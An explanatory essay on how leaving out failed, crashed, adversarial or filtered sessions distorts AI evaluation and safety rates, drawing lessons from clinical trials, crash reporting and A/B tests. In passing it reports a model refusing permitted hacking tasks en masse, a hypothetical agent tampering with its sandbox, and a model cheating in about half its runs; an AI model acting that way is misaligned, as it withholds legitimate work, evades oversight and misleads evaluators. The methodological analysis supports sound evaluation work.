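In ability tests, searches for bugs usually start because of a low score. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each been given 71 hacking tasks ten times. Its staff began by reading a sample of failed runs and found that one model often refused instead of trying. In at least 30 percent of its runs, that model did almost nothing except write refusals, usually in the tool meant for submitting answers. It used this tool 60,000 times in 710 runs. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had not tried.

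Reviewers who read only failed runs will miss passes that came from cheating, a lucky guess or a broken grader. UK AISI partly made up for this by running automatic checks on all the transcripts. No transcript was short enough to suggest a correct first guess or faulty grading.

Suppose a test of 100 tasks has 10 that reject correct answers and 10 that accept wrong ones (the numbers are again invented). A model that can solve 60 percent of tasks passes 48 of the 80 sound tasks, none of the overly strict ones and all of the overly lenient ones, so it scores 58 percent. An evaluator who investigates only the failures removes the 10 strict tasks, which raises the score to 58 of 90, or 64 percent. That is further from the true 60 percent than the original score was. Removing both kinds of faulty task gives 48 of 80, or 60 percent.

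OpenAI found both kinds of fault when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of programming ability. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an automatic filter read the instructions, tests and past attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and human software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it.

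Many of the faulty tasks rejected correct solutions or left out a requirement that the hidden tests checked. Others had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. The agents identified weak tests as the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4 percent, so this fault seems easy to miss. The other 445 tasks received no closer review. Because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, weak tests may well be more common than other faults among those 445.

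It is hard to predict how a score would change without the broken tasks. The model with the best published pass rate, 80.3 percent, failed about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents identified as broken. Removing those 200 could leave it with a score from 73 to 100 percent.

Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a method for finding questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then screens them for human review. Across nine benchmarks, 84 percent of the flagged questions had flaws, such as a grader that accepted "$5" but not "$5.00". Correcting one benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place. Human review is essential because the other 16 percent may have been difficult rather than flawed, and deleting difficult questions raises every model's score. The method is better suited to finding questions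 that reject correct answers than ones that accept wrong answers.

Removing a faulty task from an ability score is right when a reviewer can demonstrate the fault from the task itself and the task is removed for every model. OpenAI's engineers followed a good procedure by judging each task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before they looked at the model's attempt. Repairing the task and running it again is better still, because the test then still covers the same range of work. To find flaws that let wrong answers through, an evaluator has to inspect passed runs as well as failed ones, or a random sample of all runs.

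### Crashes and reruns

The model may have caused a crash that looks like an equipment fault. Suppose an agent tampers with its sandbox in 10 percent of attempts, and half of those attempts crash the sandbox while no others do. Deleting the crashed runs leaves 5 tampering runs for every 90 safe ones, a rate of 5.3 percent. Rerunning each crashed task until it finishes gives the same expected rate. The bias remains, but the results table is now complete, so readers have less reason to suspect a problem. Recording the outcome of every attempt, including the crashed ones, would show what happened.

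Studies sometimes exclude a whole model from one condition. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded all 23 runs of Grok 4.20 with the milder instruction because the model ended most of them within six messages, often without using a tool. They disclose the exclusion, and it makes little difference to their main result. Counting the 23 runs as failures would lower the rate of clean solutions from 36.0 to 34.4 percent, still well above the 26.1 percent without an instruction. The exclusion does make the cheating rate look slightly better, since Grok 4.20 cheated in about half of its runs under the other two conditions.

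An evaluator may not notice when a different model answers a blocked request. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the Claude Code programming tool recorded a switch from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8 only in a separate log entry. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

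## Adversarial and out-of-scope sessions in deployment logs

An evaluator chooses the tasks for a test, so she knows how many results there should be. Deployment has no such list, because users make whatever requests they like, and some come only to attack the system. The operator computes a rate from the sessions still in the log, and several filters may already have removed others.

### Conversations removed as toxic

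Public collections of chatbot conversations show how much data a filter can remove. For *WildChat* (2024), researchers offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. In the first million conversations, two automatic detectors (OpenAI's moderation service and a classifier called Detoxify) marked 10.5 percent of users' messages and 6.6 percent of the chatbot's replies as toxic.

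A larger release followed in August 2025, drawn from 4,804,190 conversations. Even the restricted version, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, leaves out 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's detector had flagged for sexual content involving minors. The open version, *WildChat 4.8M*, also leaves out 1,543,476 conversations, or 32.5 percent of the restricted version, in which either detector had flagged something the user or the chatbot wrote.

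The researchers recommend the open version for most purposes, and someone studying what people ask chatbots about may well not need the rest. But anyone who runs the same detectors on it to measure how often ChatGPT gives toxic answers will get a rate of zero. For other failures, such as bad medical advice, the direction of the error is hard to guess, because the filter also removed conversations in which a user was abusive and the chatbot responded well.

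The filter removed 9 percent of the conversations with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and 33 percent of all other conversations. This may be because those two models behaved better or because people used them mostly for mathematics and code, but the open version alone isn't enough to tell which.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), by contrast, deliberately kept unsafe conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations with 25 models. They did try to remove conversations containing personal information. OpenAI's detector flagged 54,427 conversations, or 5.4 percent. Zheng and colleagues expect the true share of harmful conversations to be higher, because they found many that the detector had missed.

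WildChat's 32.5 percent is six times that figure, but its users weren't necessarily six times as toxic, because WildChat counted a conversation if either of two detectors flagged it. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that people had chosen to share from five chatbot services, 6.8 to 9.7 percent contained toxic messages from users and 3.0 to 5.8 percent contained toxic replies, depending on the detector.

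Researchers can also miss failures by shortening conversations. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), a benchmark drawn from the same service as LMSYS-Chat-1M, excludes noisy and non-English inputs and covers only the first exchange of each conversation, so it can't capture attacks that need several messages to work.

### Users who opted out or were banned

Public logs include only users who consent, and those users may be unusual. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, warns that its anonymous service may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site requiring registration. A company that analyses only the chats users agree to share may instead miss dangerous requests, if people switch off sharing before making them.

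Bans are trickier because any harm they prevent is a real improvement, but deleting a banned attacker's earlier sessions is an exclusion. The ban itself only stops further sessions if he doesn't open a new account. Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions in a month and 200 failures, a rate of 0.20 percent. It bans fifty users before the month ends, and they account for 500 of the sessions and 120 of the failures. An analyst who queries only the accounts still open at the end of the month will find 80 failures in 99,500 sessions, or 0.08 percent, and may not know that the query left anyone out.

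Time limits on log storage make filtering mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic requires traffic from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days for safety purposes, then deletes it in almost all cases. This protects customers' privacy, but an analyst who discovers a faulty filter in the third month can no longer recompute the first month's rate.

### Traffic labelled adversarial

Developers pay people to attack the systems they build, a practice called red-teaming. Operators have good reason to exclude those sessions from safety rates, but excluding every session labeled as red-teaming can hide unsafe behavior.

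The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August risk report. For eleven months, the company's filters did not run on the conversations of roughly 50,000 contractors. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of any flags. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human message from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming exercises.

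Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. So labels about who wrote the messages, or why, kept 95 percent of the flagged transcripts out of the main review. Most of those labels are probably right, but Anthropic wrote that someone planning harm could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A job title is weak evidence of intent, so the 30 random transcripts are the most useful part of the review for checking the labels.

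### Requests outside the product's purpose

An operator can also label a session "out of scope" because the user asked for something the product was never meant to handle. Suppose a bank's assistant has 48,000 conversations about banking, with 24 failures, and 2,000 about other things, such as medicines, with 20 failures. Excluding the out-of-scope conversations lowers the failure rate from 0.088 percent to 0.05 percent.

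Because the bank never offered medical advice as a service, the assistant should have declined to give any, but on 20 occasions it gave dangerous advice instead. Its failure rate outside banking is 1 percent, twenty times the rate within it. If the bank drops these conversations, it loses the evidence that the assistant doesn't stay within its purpose.

The boundary can also move. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that redrawing the boundary cut these handovers by about 85 percent in the company's testing. (Anthropic uses "in scope" in the reverse sense, for material that the filter is supposed to catch.) A failure rate calculated over the sessions that Fable 5 answers itself now includes many everyday health questions that it used to leave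 out, so the rate could fall even if the model answers each question the same way as before.

### What companies publish about live traffic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress and reports how much an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. The last column below is derived from the test scores OpenAI published for the old and new versions.

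| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor responses, live traffic | Fall in poor responses, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 94% |

The first two columns estimate how often people show signs of distress, not how well ChatGPT responds, so they aren't safety rates. The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, and a reader who confuses the two could easily misjudge the scale. For suicide, the definitions also differ. The figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

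OpenAI reports only relative changes in the rate of poor responses in live traffic. A 65 percent fall could be from 60 percent to 21 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. The test scores can't supply the actual rates, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also doesn't say whether "messages" includes ChatGPT's own replies.

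OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms for its detector to find enough of the real cases. These false alarms can lower any failure rate calculated within the detected group. If 100 people in crisis receive 10 poor responses, the rate is 10 percent. If the detector also flags 300 ordinary conversations with no poor responses, the rate drops to 2.5 percent.

Anthropic's best-documented figures describe how often its filters intervene. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. It flagged 0.05 percent of queries, which they report as an 87 percent fall from the previous generation's 0.38 percent. But the 0.38 percent was originally an increase in refusals, not a share of queries flagged. Their table lists the previous generation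 at 0.073 percent, which makes the fall about a third.

In a public summary, Anthropic describes the older filter's extra refusals as falling on "harmless queries". The new 0.05 percent figure is a share of all queries. It counts correct blocks and false alarms together and excludes harmful requests that the filter missed.

Cunningham and colleagues also provide a rare direct comparison between a public log and live traffic. They set two of their systems to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the same systems flagged 0.073 and 0.038 percent.

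For Fable 5, Anthropic switched to reporting by session. It said at launch that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions, but didn't define a session. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that the figure means something different for a short chat than for an AI agent that works for eight hours. If a filter had a 0.1 percent chance of triggering on each request, independently of the others, it would trigger in about 5 percent of sessions with 50 requests and 39 percent of sessions with 500. These numbers are illustrative, since real triggers cluster by topic.

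Anthropic also planned a hidden safeguard that would make Fable 5 less effective for developing competing models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30 percent of their traffic. If they together sent 3 percent of all traffic, it would have affected 1 percent of their traffic. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible to users.

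A plain count avoids this kind of dilution. Anthropic lists 15,079 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, and harmless traffic doesn't reduce that number. But the count will probably grow as more people use the product, so it is a poor measure of whether the product is getting safer.

### Driverless cars have written rules

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, under rules that address several of the same problems. According to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021), companies had to report alleged crashes even if they hadn't verified the facts, so doubtful cases entered the record and could be corrected later. A crash also counts if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of impact, so handing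 over control at the last moment doesn't keep a crash off the record.

In 2025, NHTSA amended the order for the third time. Its public charts now sort crashes by the system that was engaged beforehand, rather than by the system the car had. NHTSA uses the latest version of each report.

The order covers crashes, so it misses other kinds of harm. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Incidents like this rarely appear in the federal data.

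Waymo divides its reported crashes by the miles its cars drove without a human driver, which totaled 271.3 million through June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares the rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes how the human figures also match the type of vehicle and road.

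Very minor crashes are hard to compare with human driving. In 45 percent of Waymo's reported crashes, the estimated change in speed was less than 1 mile per hour, and Waymo says it can't yet estimate a reliable human rate for these. People seldom report such minor crashes, so comparing all of Waymo's crashes with reported human ones is unfair to Waymo, but removing them only from Waymo's count could be unfair to human drivers. In an earlier analysis, Waymo's rate of crashes with any damage or injury was significantly lower than the human rate in three of six comparisons. Excluding the smallest bumps removed about half of Waymo's crashes and made its rate much lower than the human rate, by a statistically significant margin, in all but one comparison.

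Readers can check the effect of such choices because Waymo (2025) publishes a list of crashes with their federal report numbers and comparison groups. It also keeps old versions of the data and explains changes in method. A chatbot company couldn't publish its conversations this way, but it could publish how many sessions and failures each exclusion rule removed.

### When counting everything misleads

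Some people in the industry think the federal rules count too many events. Marsh (2026), in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, objects that "crash" includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. Counting crashes regardless of fault for both humans and machines addresses much of this complaint. The problem is worse in chatbot logs because users can send almost any number of harmless requests or attacks.

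*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) shows how repetitive a real log can be. Removing duplicates and overlap with an earlier release left 1,016,665 English conversations from the open WildChat data. A filter for frequently repeated strings of text then removed 76 percent of them. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring such logs, shows a distinct cluster of requests for image-generator prompts. If the users behind a popular harmless template left, the failure rate would rise even though the chatbot had not changed.

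Zheng and colleagues published conversations that show the effect of attacks. They count a conversation as an attempt if the detector flagged any of the user's messages, and as a success if it flagged any of the model's replies.

| Model | Attempts as a share of all conversations | Successes per conversation | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 3.2% | 2.7% | 84.5% |
| Vicuna-33B | 22.8% | 21.6% | 94.9% |
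| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.3% | 1.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 29.6% |

Across all conversations, Vicuna-33B looks eight times as bad as Vicuna-13B, mostly because users tried to misuse it seven times as often. GPT-4 looks slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo across all conversations, though that difference could be due to chance. It looks much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo per misuse attempt.

The rate per attempt isn't a fair comparison either, because users chose what to send to each model. When Zheng and colleagues gave both GPT models the same 50 jailbreak conversations, each failed on 34 percent, so GPT-4's apparent advantage may have come from users sending it weaker attacks.

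An operator tracking one product over time has the same difficulty. In the invented example below, the product gets a new model in April and a jailbreak spreads online. In May, another update makes the model easier to attack, and a script starts sending 300,000 harmless requests a month.

| Month | Ordinary sessions | Adversarial sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 98 failures in 98,000 (0.10%) | 200 in 2,000 (10%) | 0.30% |
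| April | 47 failures in 94,000 (0.05%) | 480 in 6,000 (8%) | 0.53% |
| May | 98 failures in 398,000 (0.02%) | 300 in 2,000 (15%) | 0.10% |

The rate over all sessions rises in April, even though the model improved on both kinds of traffic, and falls in May, even though attacks succeeded almost twice as often. The filtered rate, which covers only ordinary sessions, correctly shows the improvement in April but makes May look like the best of the three months.

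With both rates and the size of each group, a reader can see what happened and calculate what each month's overall rate would have been with March's mix of 98 percent ordinary and 2 percent adversarial sessions. That rate is 0.30 percent in March, 0.21 percent in April and 0.32 percent in May. The script still isn't visible in May's ordinary rate, but the ordinary group has quadrupled in size while its failures have only returned to 98. An operator who noticed this could report the scripted traffic in a separate row.

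Separate ordinary and adversarial rates depend on how sessions are labeled, and reviewing only the failures distorts both rates, as it does with faulty test tasks. Suppose reviewers read March's 98 ordinary failures and decide that half came from people attacking the system. Moving those 49 sessions to the adversarial group halves the ordinary rate to 0.05 percent and raises the adversarial rate to 12.2 percent. If the reviewers had also checked the safe sessions, they might have found hundreds of failed attacks to move too. The rate over all sessions is 0.30 percent regardless of labeling, so it is worth publishing too.

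## What clinical trials learned from leaving patients out

Reviewers who classify a session after they know it failed repeat an old mistake from medicine. In the late 1970s, a drug company made similar decisions about patients who had died, and an advisory committee recommended approving its drug based on the results.

### The Anturane trial

Sulfinpyrazone, sold as Anturane, is a gout drug that also affects platelets, which help blood clot. Its maker, Ciba-Geigy, hoped it would protect people who had recently had a heart attack. Starting in September 1975, the Anturane Reinfarction Trial randomly assigned more than 1,500 patients to the drug or a placebo 25 to 35 days after their heart attacks. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors were supposed to know who was taking which.

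The company reported 62 cardiac deaths on placebo and 43 on Anturane. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time (a p-value of 0.058), which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

Temple (2018), in *Data Quality*, describes what he and other reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found when they recounted the deaths. The company had excluded some deaths as "non-analyzable" because the patients died within seven days of starting treatment, before the drug was expected to work, or more than seven days after stopping it, when any effect would have worn off. It had excluded others as "ineligible" because the patients should not have been in the trial or had not taken their pills.

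| Deaths counted | Placebo | Anturane | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the company reported them | 62 | 43 | 0.058 |
| With ineligible patients restored | 63 | 51 | above 0.2 |
| With non-analyzable deaths restored as well | 82 | 65 | 0.162 |

The seven-day rule excluded 33 deaths but barely changed the comparison. The Anturane group had 21 percent fewer deaths than the placebo group when those deaths were counted and 19 percent fewer when they weren't. The ineligibility decisions excluded only nine deaths, but eight were in the Anturane group, so leaving them out increased the apparent reduction from 19 to 31 percent.

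Three of the nine patients were found, after their deaths, not to have taken their pills. The other six, all on Anturane, had another illness, had joined the trial too long after their heart attack, or had a similar eligibility problem. Temple calls these removals "ridiculous". Much of the eligibility information had existed from the start, but the company acted on it only after the patients died.

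The nine patients made up about 0.6 percent of the trial. They accounted for 16 percent of the Anturane deaths and less than 2 percent of the placebo deaths. Excluding them is an example of differential exclusion, which removes different shares or kinds of cases from the groups being compared.

The reviewers also found a problem with how the company classified deaths. The company's most striking claim was that Anturane had cut sudden deaths in the first six months from 24 to 6, although the trial was designed to measure all cardiovascular deaths over the whole period. When a patient on Anturane died 26 days after a second heart attack, the company attributed the death to that heart attack, but it classified a placebo patient's death 20 days after a second heart attack as sudden.

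Temple reread about half of the death records, and the count of early sudden deaths changed to 18 on placebo and 11 on Anturane. He worked alone, knew which treatment each patient had received, and focused on the early sudden deaths, so his figures aren't a reliable correction. But they show that the original result depended heavily on who classified the deaths.

The FDA refused approval in April 1980, five months after its advisory committee recommended the drug for preventing sudden death. Temple and Pledger published their critique that December. Temple says it is still unclear how the bias arose, or whether the committee that assigned causes of death knew which patients were taking the drug.

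### Men who took their placebo

Another heart trial showed why the three removals for untaken pills are risky, though they may seem the most reasonable of the nine, since a drug can't help someone who doesn't swallow it.

The Coronary Drug Project tested several drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. It assigned 1,103 men to clofibrate, which lowers blood fats, and 2,789 to a placebo. Within five years, 20.0 percent of the clofibrate group and 20.9 percent of the placebo group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

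In 1980 the investigators divided each group by whether the men had taken at least 80 percent of their pills. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the five-year death rates:

| | Took at least 80% of pills | Took fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The gap in deaths between men who took their pills and men who didn't is even wider on placebo than on clofibrate. Placebo pills couldn't have prevented those deaths, so the two groups of men must have been different. Perhaps the men who took their pills had healthier habits, or perhaps the others stopped because they were getting sicker. Without the placebo figures, the clofibrate figures would suggest that the drug saves lives if people take it.

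Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial only reduced the gap among placebo patients from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. The gap was even wider in a trial of aspirin after heart attacks, where 5.1 percent of placebo patients who took their pills reliably died, compared with 22.0 percent of those who didn't.

Comparing the reliable clofibrate takers with the whole placebo group gives death rates of 15.0 and 19.4 percent, a difference an analyst might have credited to the drug. Comparing reliable takers in both groups gives 15.0 and 15.1 percent, which agrees with the result for the full groups. But the second comparison works only if the same kinds of men keep taking their pills in both groups. If a drug has unpleasant side effects, the people who persist with it may be healthier than those who persist with a placebo, and an analyst could not tell this from the death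 rates alone.

Even this analysis covered only 2,695 of the 2,789 men on placebo. Leaving out the other 94, about 3 percent of the group, lowered the death rate from 20.9 to 19.4 percent, which implies that about 60 of them had died. Many presumably died before anyone could measure how reliably they took their pills.

Murray and Hernán (2016) argue in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* that researchers may have drawn too strong a lesson from that trial. The original investigators had assumed that a man who missed a clinic visit had taken no pills, although men close to death were more likely to miss visits. Murray and Hernán instead assumed that he was still taking his pills as reliably as he had been at his last visit.

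They also used information clinics recorded during the trial, such as new chest pain or heart failure. They estimated how likely each man was to keep taking his pills given his health so far, and gave more weight to men whose pill-taking was unlikely by that estimate. With these changes, the gap on placebo fell to 2.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.1 to 7.0. The result is consistent with no difference, but also with a sizeable one.

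The adjustment was possible because the clinics had planned to see the men every four months. To adjust for dropped sessions, an AI evaluator would need comparable records of what happened before each one was dropped. Waibl and colleagues had no record of why some of Claude's replies were missing, so they had little to adjust with.

### Intention to treat and its variants

Trial analysts commonly choose between three ways of deciding whose outcomes to compare:

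- **Intention-to-treat analysis** compares all patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whatever treatment they went on to receive.
- **Modified intention-to-treat analysis** starts with the same groups but leaves out some patients, such as those who never took a first dose. Researchers use different rules, so the term means little unless they state theirs.
- **Per-protocol analysis** compares only the patients who followed the treatment plan.

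The argument for the first approach goes back at least to 1941, when Joseph Bell reported a trial of a whooping cough vaccine. Some families refused the vaccine, and others could get one elsewhere. Bell compared the two groups of children as he had selected them, because he knew of no way to sort them by actual vaccination without destroying the randomness of the selection.

Random assignment doesn't depend on a patient's health or habits, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Whether a patient later stops taking the drug or misses a visit can depend on both the treatment and the patient's health. If the analysis excludes patients who did either, the remaining groups are no longer guaranteed to be alike on average.

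*What is meant by intention to treat analysis?* (Hollis and Campbell, 1999) describes a trial that compared surgery with drugs for chest pain. Some patients assigned to surgery died before their operation. Leaving them out makes surgery look safer than it was, because patients in the drug group who died just as early still count.

Some exclusions are harmless. In a trial of a drug that prevents transplant rejection, researchers can leave out patients who never had the transplant. The drug can only help patients who receive one, and taking the drug or a placebo beforehand is unlikely to affect who does. Hollis and Campbell also accept removing patients who turn out not to have met the entry criteria, as long as researchers recheck both groups in the same way.

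Akl, Briel and colleagues (2012) use a stricter test in *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up*. They accept an exclusion only if the information that made the patient ineligible was available at the start and the people deciding didn't know which treatment the patient was on. The equivalent for AI evaluations would be to have exclusions decided by a reviewer who sees the prompt but not the response or the model's name.

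### How often exclusions matter

Trials reported as using intention-to-treat analysis don't always fully do so. Hollis and Campbell reviewed all randomised trials published in 1997 in four leading medical journals. About half, 119, mentioned intention to treat. Twelve of these left out patients who had never started their treatment, and three more did not analyse all patients as assigned. One of those three, a trial of hernia surgery, was described as an intention-to-treat analysis of everyone but left out 57 patients, including some who had received the wrong operation.

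Of the 119 trials, 89 lacked the main outcome for some patients, and 44 of those left those patients out of the analysis. Three counted them in the denominator but not the numerator, which assumes that none of them had the event. Only one trial reported how its result would change if the missing outcomes were handled differently.

The survey shows how common the practice was but doesn't measure how much it changed the results. *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials* (Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues, 2009) measured this by comparing trials that analysed every patient with trials that excluded some. It covered 167 trials of treatments for arthritis of the hip or knee, taken from 14 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier trials. The outcome was patient-rated pain.

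Only 39 trials clearly included every patient in their analysis. In the other 128, treatments looked better by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which is a quarter to a half of the benefit of a typical arthritis treatment. However, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.29 in the same direction to 0.04 in the opposite direction, so this difference could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the effect of exclusions varies between treatments. In four of the 14 meta-analyses, trials with exclusions showed significantly larger benefits than those without, and in one they showed significantly smaller benefits. Nüesch and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias is hard to predict. When they kept only the trials without exclusions, six meta-analyses lost statistical significance, though partly because far fewer trials were left to pool.

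The study compares separate trials, so exclusions may not explain all of the difference. Trials with exclusions were older and tended to be less carefully run in other ways. The result changed little after adjusting for whether researchers had hidden the upcoming assignments or kept patients unaware of their treatment, but other weaknesses could still have contributed.

Akl and colleagues avoided this problem by recalculating results within each trial. They studied 235 trials, published in five leading journals from 2005 to 2007, that had found a significant effect on a yes-or-no outcome that matters to patients, such as death. Of these, 191 had lost track of some patients, with a median loss of 6 percent. In 160 trials, the result stayed significant in a simple recalculation without the missing patients. The team then tested how different assumptions about what had happened to those patients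 changed the results of these 160 trials.

If all the missing patients in the treatment group had the bad outcome and none in the control group did, 58 percent of the results would lose statistical significance. Akl and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic. Under assumptions they found plausible, in which missing patients had the bad outcome more often than the others, between 0 and 33 percent of the results would lose significance.

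A loss of 6 percent can matter this much because the outcomes were often uncommon. In the median trial, researchers lost track of one patient for every four who had the outcome. An AI evaluator can calculate the same kind of ratio, of ungraded sessions to failures.

Results seem more robust when trials lose fewer patients. *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* covers 117 heart trials published from 2014 to 2018, with a median loss of 2 percent. Under a range of plausible assumptions about the missing patients' outcomes, 2 to 16 percent of the results lost statistical significance. The two reviews used somewhat different assumptions, so better follow-up may explain only part of the improvement.

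### A bot filter that reversed a result

Web companies run randomised trials called A/B tests, which show each visitor one of two versions of a page. They often use automatic filters to remove bots, programs whose visits would distort figures about human behaviour.

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site. Microsoft increased the number of slides in a rotating display from 12 to 16, expecting people to use it more, but the results showed a significant drop in engagement.

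The bot filter caused the apparent drop. It used the number of different actions a visitor took as one sign of a bot, and the extra slides made some people so active that it removed them as bots. After Microsoft adjusted the filter, the same test showed a big increase in engagement.

The investigation began because the version with 16 slides had fewer visitors than expected. This is a sample ratio mismatch, a difference between the planned and observed split of participants that is too large to be chance. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019) compares it to a fever because both can have many causes.

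The check is a standard chi-square test on the number of participants in each group. If a company plans an even split and gets 5,020 visitors in one group and 4,980 in the other, the difference is ordinary, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 69 percent of the time. With a hundred times as many visitors, the same proportions give 502,000 and 498,000, and the probability of a gap at least that large falls to about 1 in 16,000.

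According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company runs this check before it reveals any results. A test fails if the probability is below 0.0005, and about 6 percent of the company's tests do.

The check only detects unequal group sizes. It would have missed the problem in the Anturane trial, where removing eight deaths from one group and one from the other changed the ratio of patients between the groups by only about 1 percent.

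### Two model versions, the same prompts

Operators remove AI sessions as anomalous for similar reasons, such as an unusual number of messages or tool calls. A new model version that works longer before stopping would trigger such a filter more often, just as the extra slides did.

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 1,000 harmful prompts to an old and a new version of a model, and each gives 50 unsafe responses. She removes very long responses as malformed. The new version writes long responses when it complies, so the rule removes 60 of its responses, including 25 unsafe ones, and 10 of the old version's, including 2 unsafe ones.

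| Prompts counted | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |
| Each version's own remaining prompts | 48 of 990 (4.8%) | 25 of 940 (2.7%) |
| Prompts that remain for both versions | 43 of 930 (4.6%) | 25 of 930 (2.7%) |

The new version appears much safer even though the two are equally unsafe. Restricting the comparison to prompts that remain for both versions barely helps here, because the evaluator has still selected those prompts mainly by discarding the new version's failures. The last row assumes that the old version failed on 5 of the 60 prompts removed for the new one, and that the new version failed on none of the 10 removed for the old one.

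Intention-to-treat analysis would keep all 1,000 prompts for each version. Sending both versions the same prompts is even better than random assignment, because the two sets are identical rather than similar on average. But like the benefit of random assignment, this advantage applies only to the full sets.

The web companies' check would not detect a problem here. A random even split would produce a gap as large as the one between 990 and 940 responses about a quarter of the time. But the evaluator sent exactly 1,000 prompts to each version, so she can compare the removals directly. If the rule affects both versions equally, the chance of a split as uneven as 10 to 60 is less than one in a million.

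*Taxonomy Of Causes*, a guide based on the 2019 paper by Fabijan and colleagues, explains how to prevent the problem. If a filter uses only information from before participants were assigned to a version, the version they see can't affect who is removed. For a fixed set of prompts, this means filtering by the prompt, not the response.

This rule is harder to follow in a live A/B test, because only the user's opening message is independent of the version. If the new version refuses more often, some users will rephrase their requests in ways that look like a jailbreak. A filter that removes conversations containing adversarial messages will then remove more of the new version's conversations, even though both groups of users started with the same intentions. Filtering only on opening messages would avoid this but would miss attackers who start with small talk.

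### Where the analogy with trials fails

Many published safety rates describe a single system, so errors from exclusions can't cancel out as they can when two groups are compared. The Anturane trial's seven-day rule barely changed the comparison between drug and placebo because it removed similar shares of the deaths from both groups. But it removed 22 percent of all deaths (33 of 147), so a death rate estimated from the remaining deaths would have been much too low. Similarly, an exclusion rule that barely affects a comparison between two AI models can still make both of their published rates too low.

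Random assignment also doesn't make the sessions typical of real use. A trial can show that one treatment works better than another even if its patients are healthier than most. But a company that says its chatbot fails in 0.1 percent of conversations needs those conversations to resemble the ones its customers have.

An evaluator can also keep a session in the count without knowing its outcome. If she removed a run for cheating or a response for its length, she can restore it because she can still see what happened. If the grader returned no verdict, she can restore the session to the denominator, but she doesn't know whether to count it in the numerator. White, Horton and colleagues (2011) point out in *Strategy for intention to treat analysis in randomised trials* that patients with no recorded outcomes can contribute to a result only through assumptions that nobody can test.

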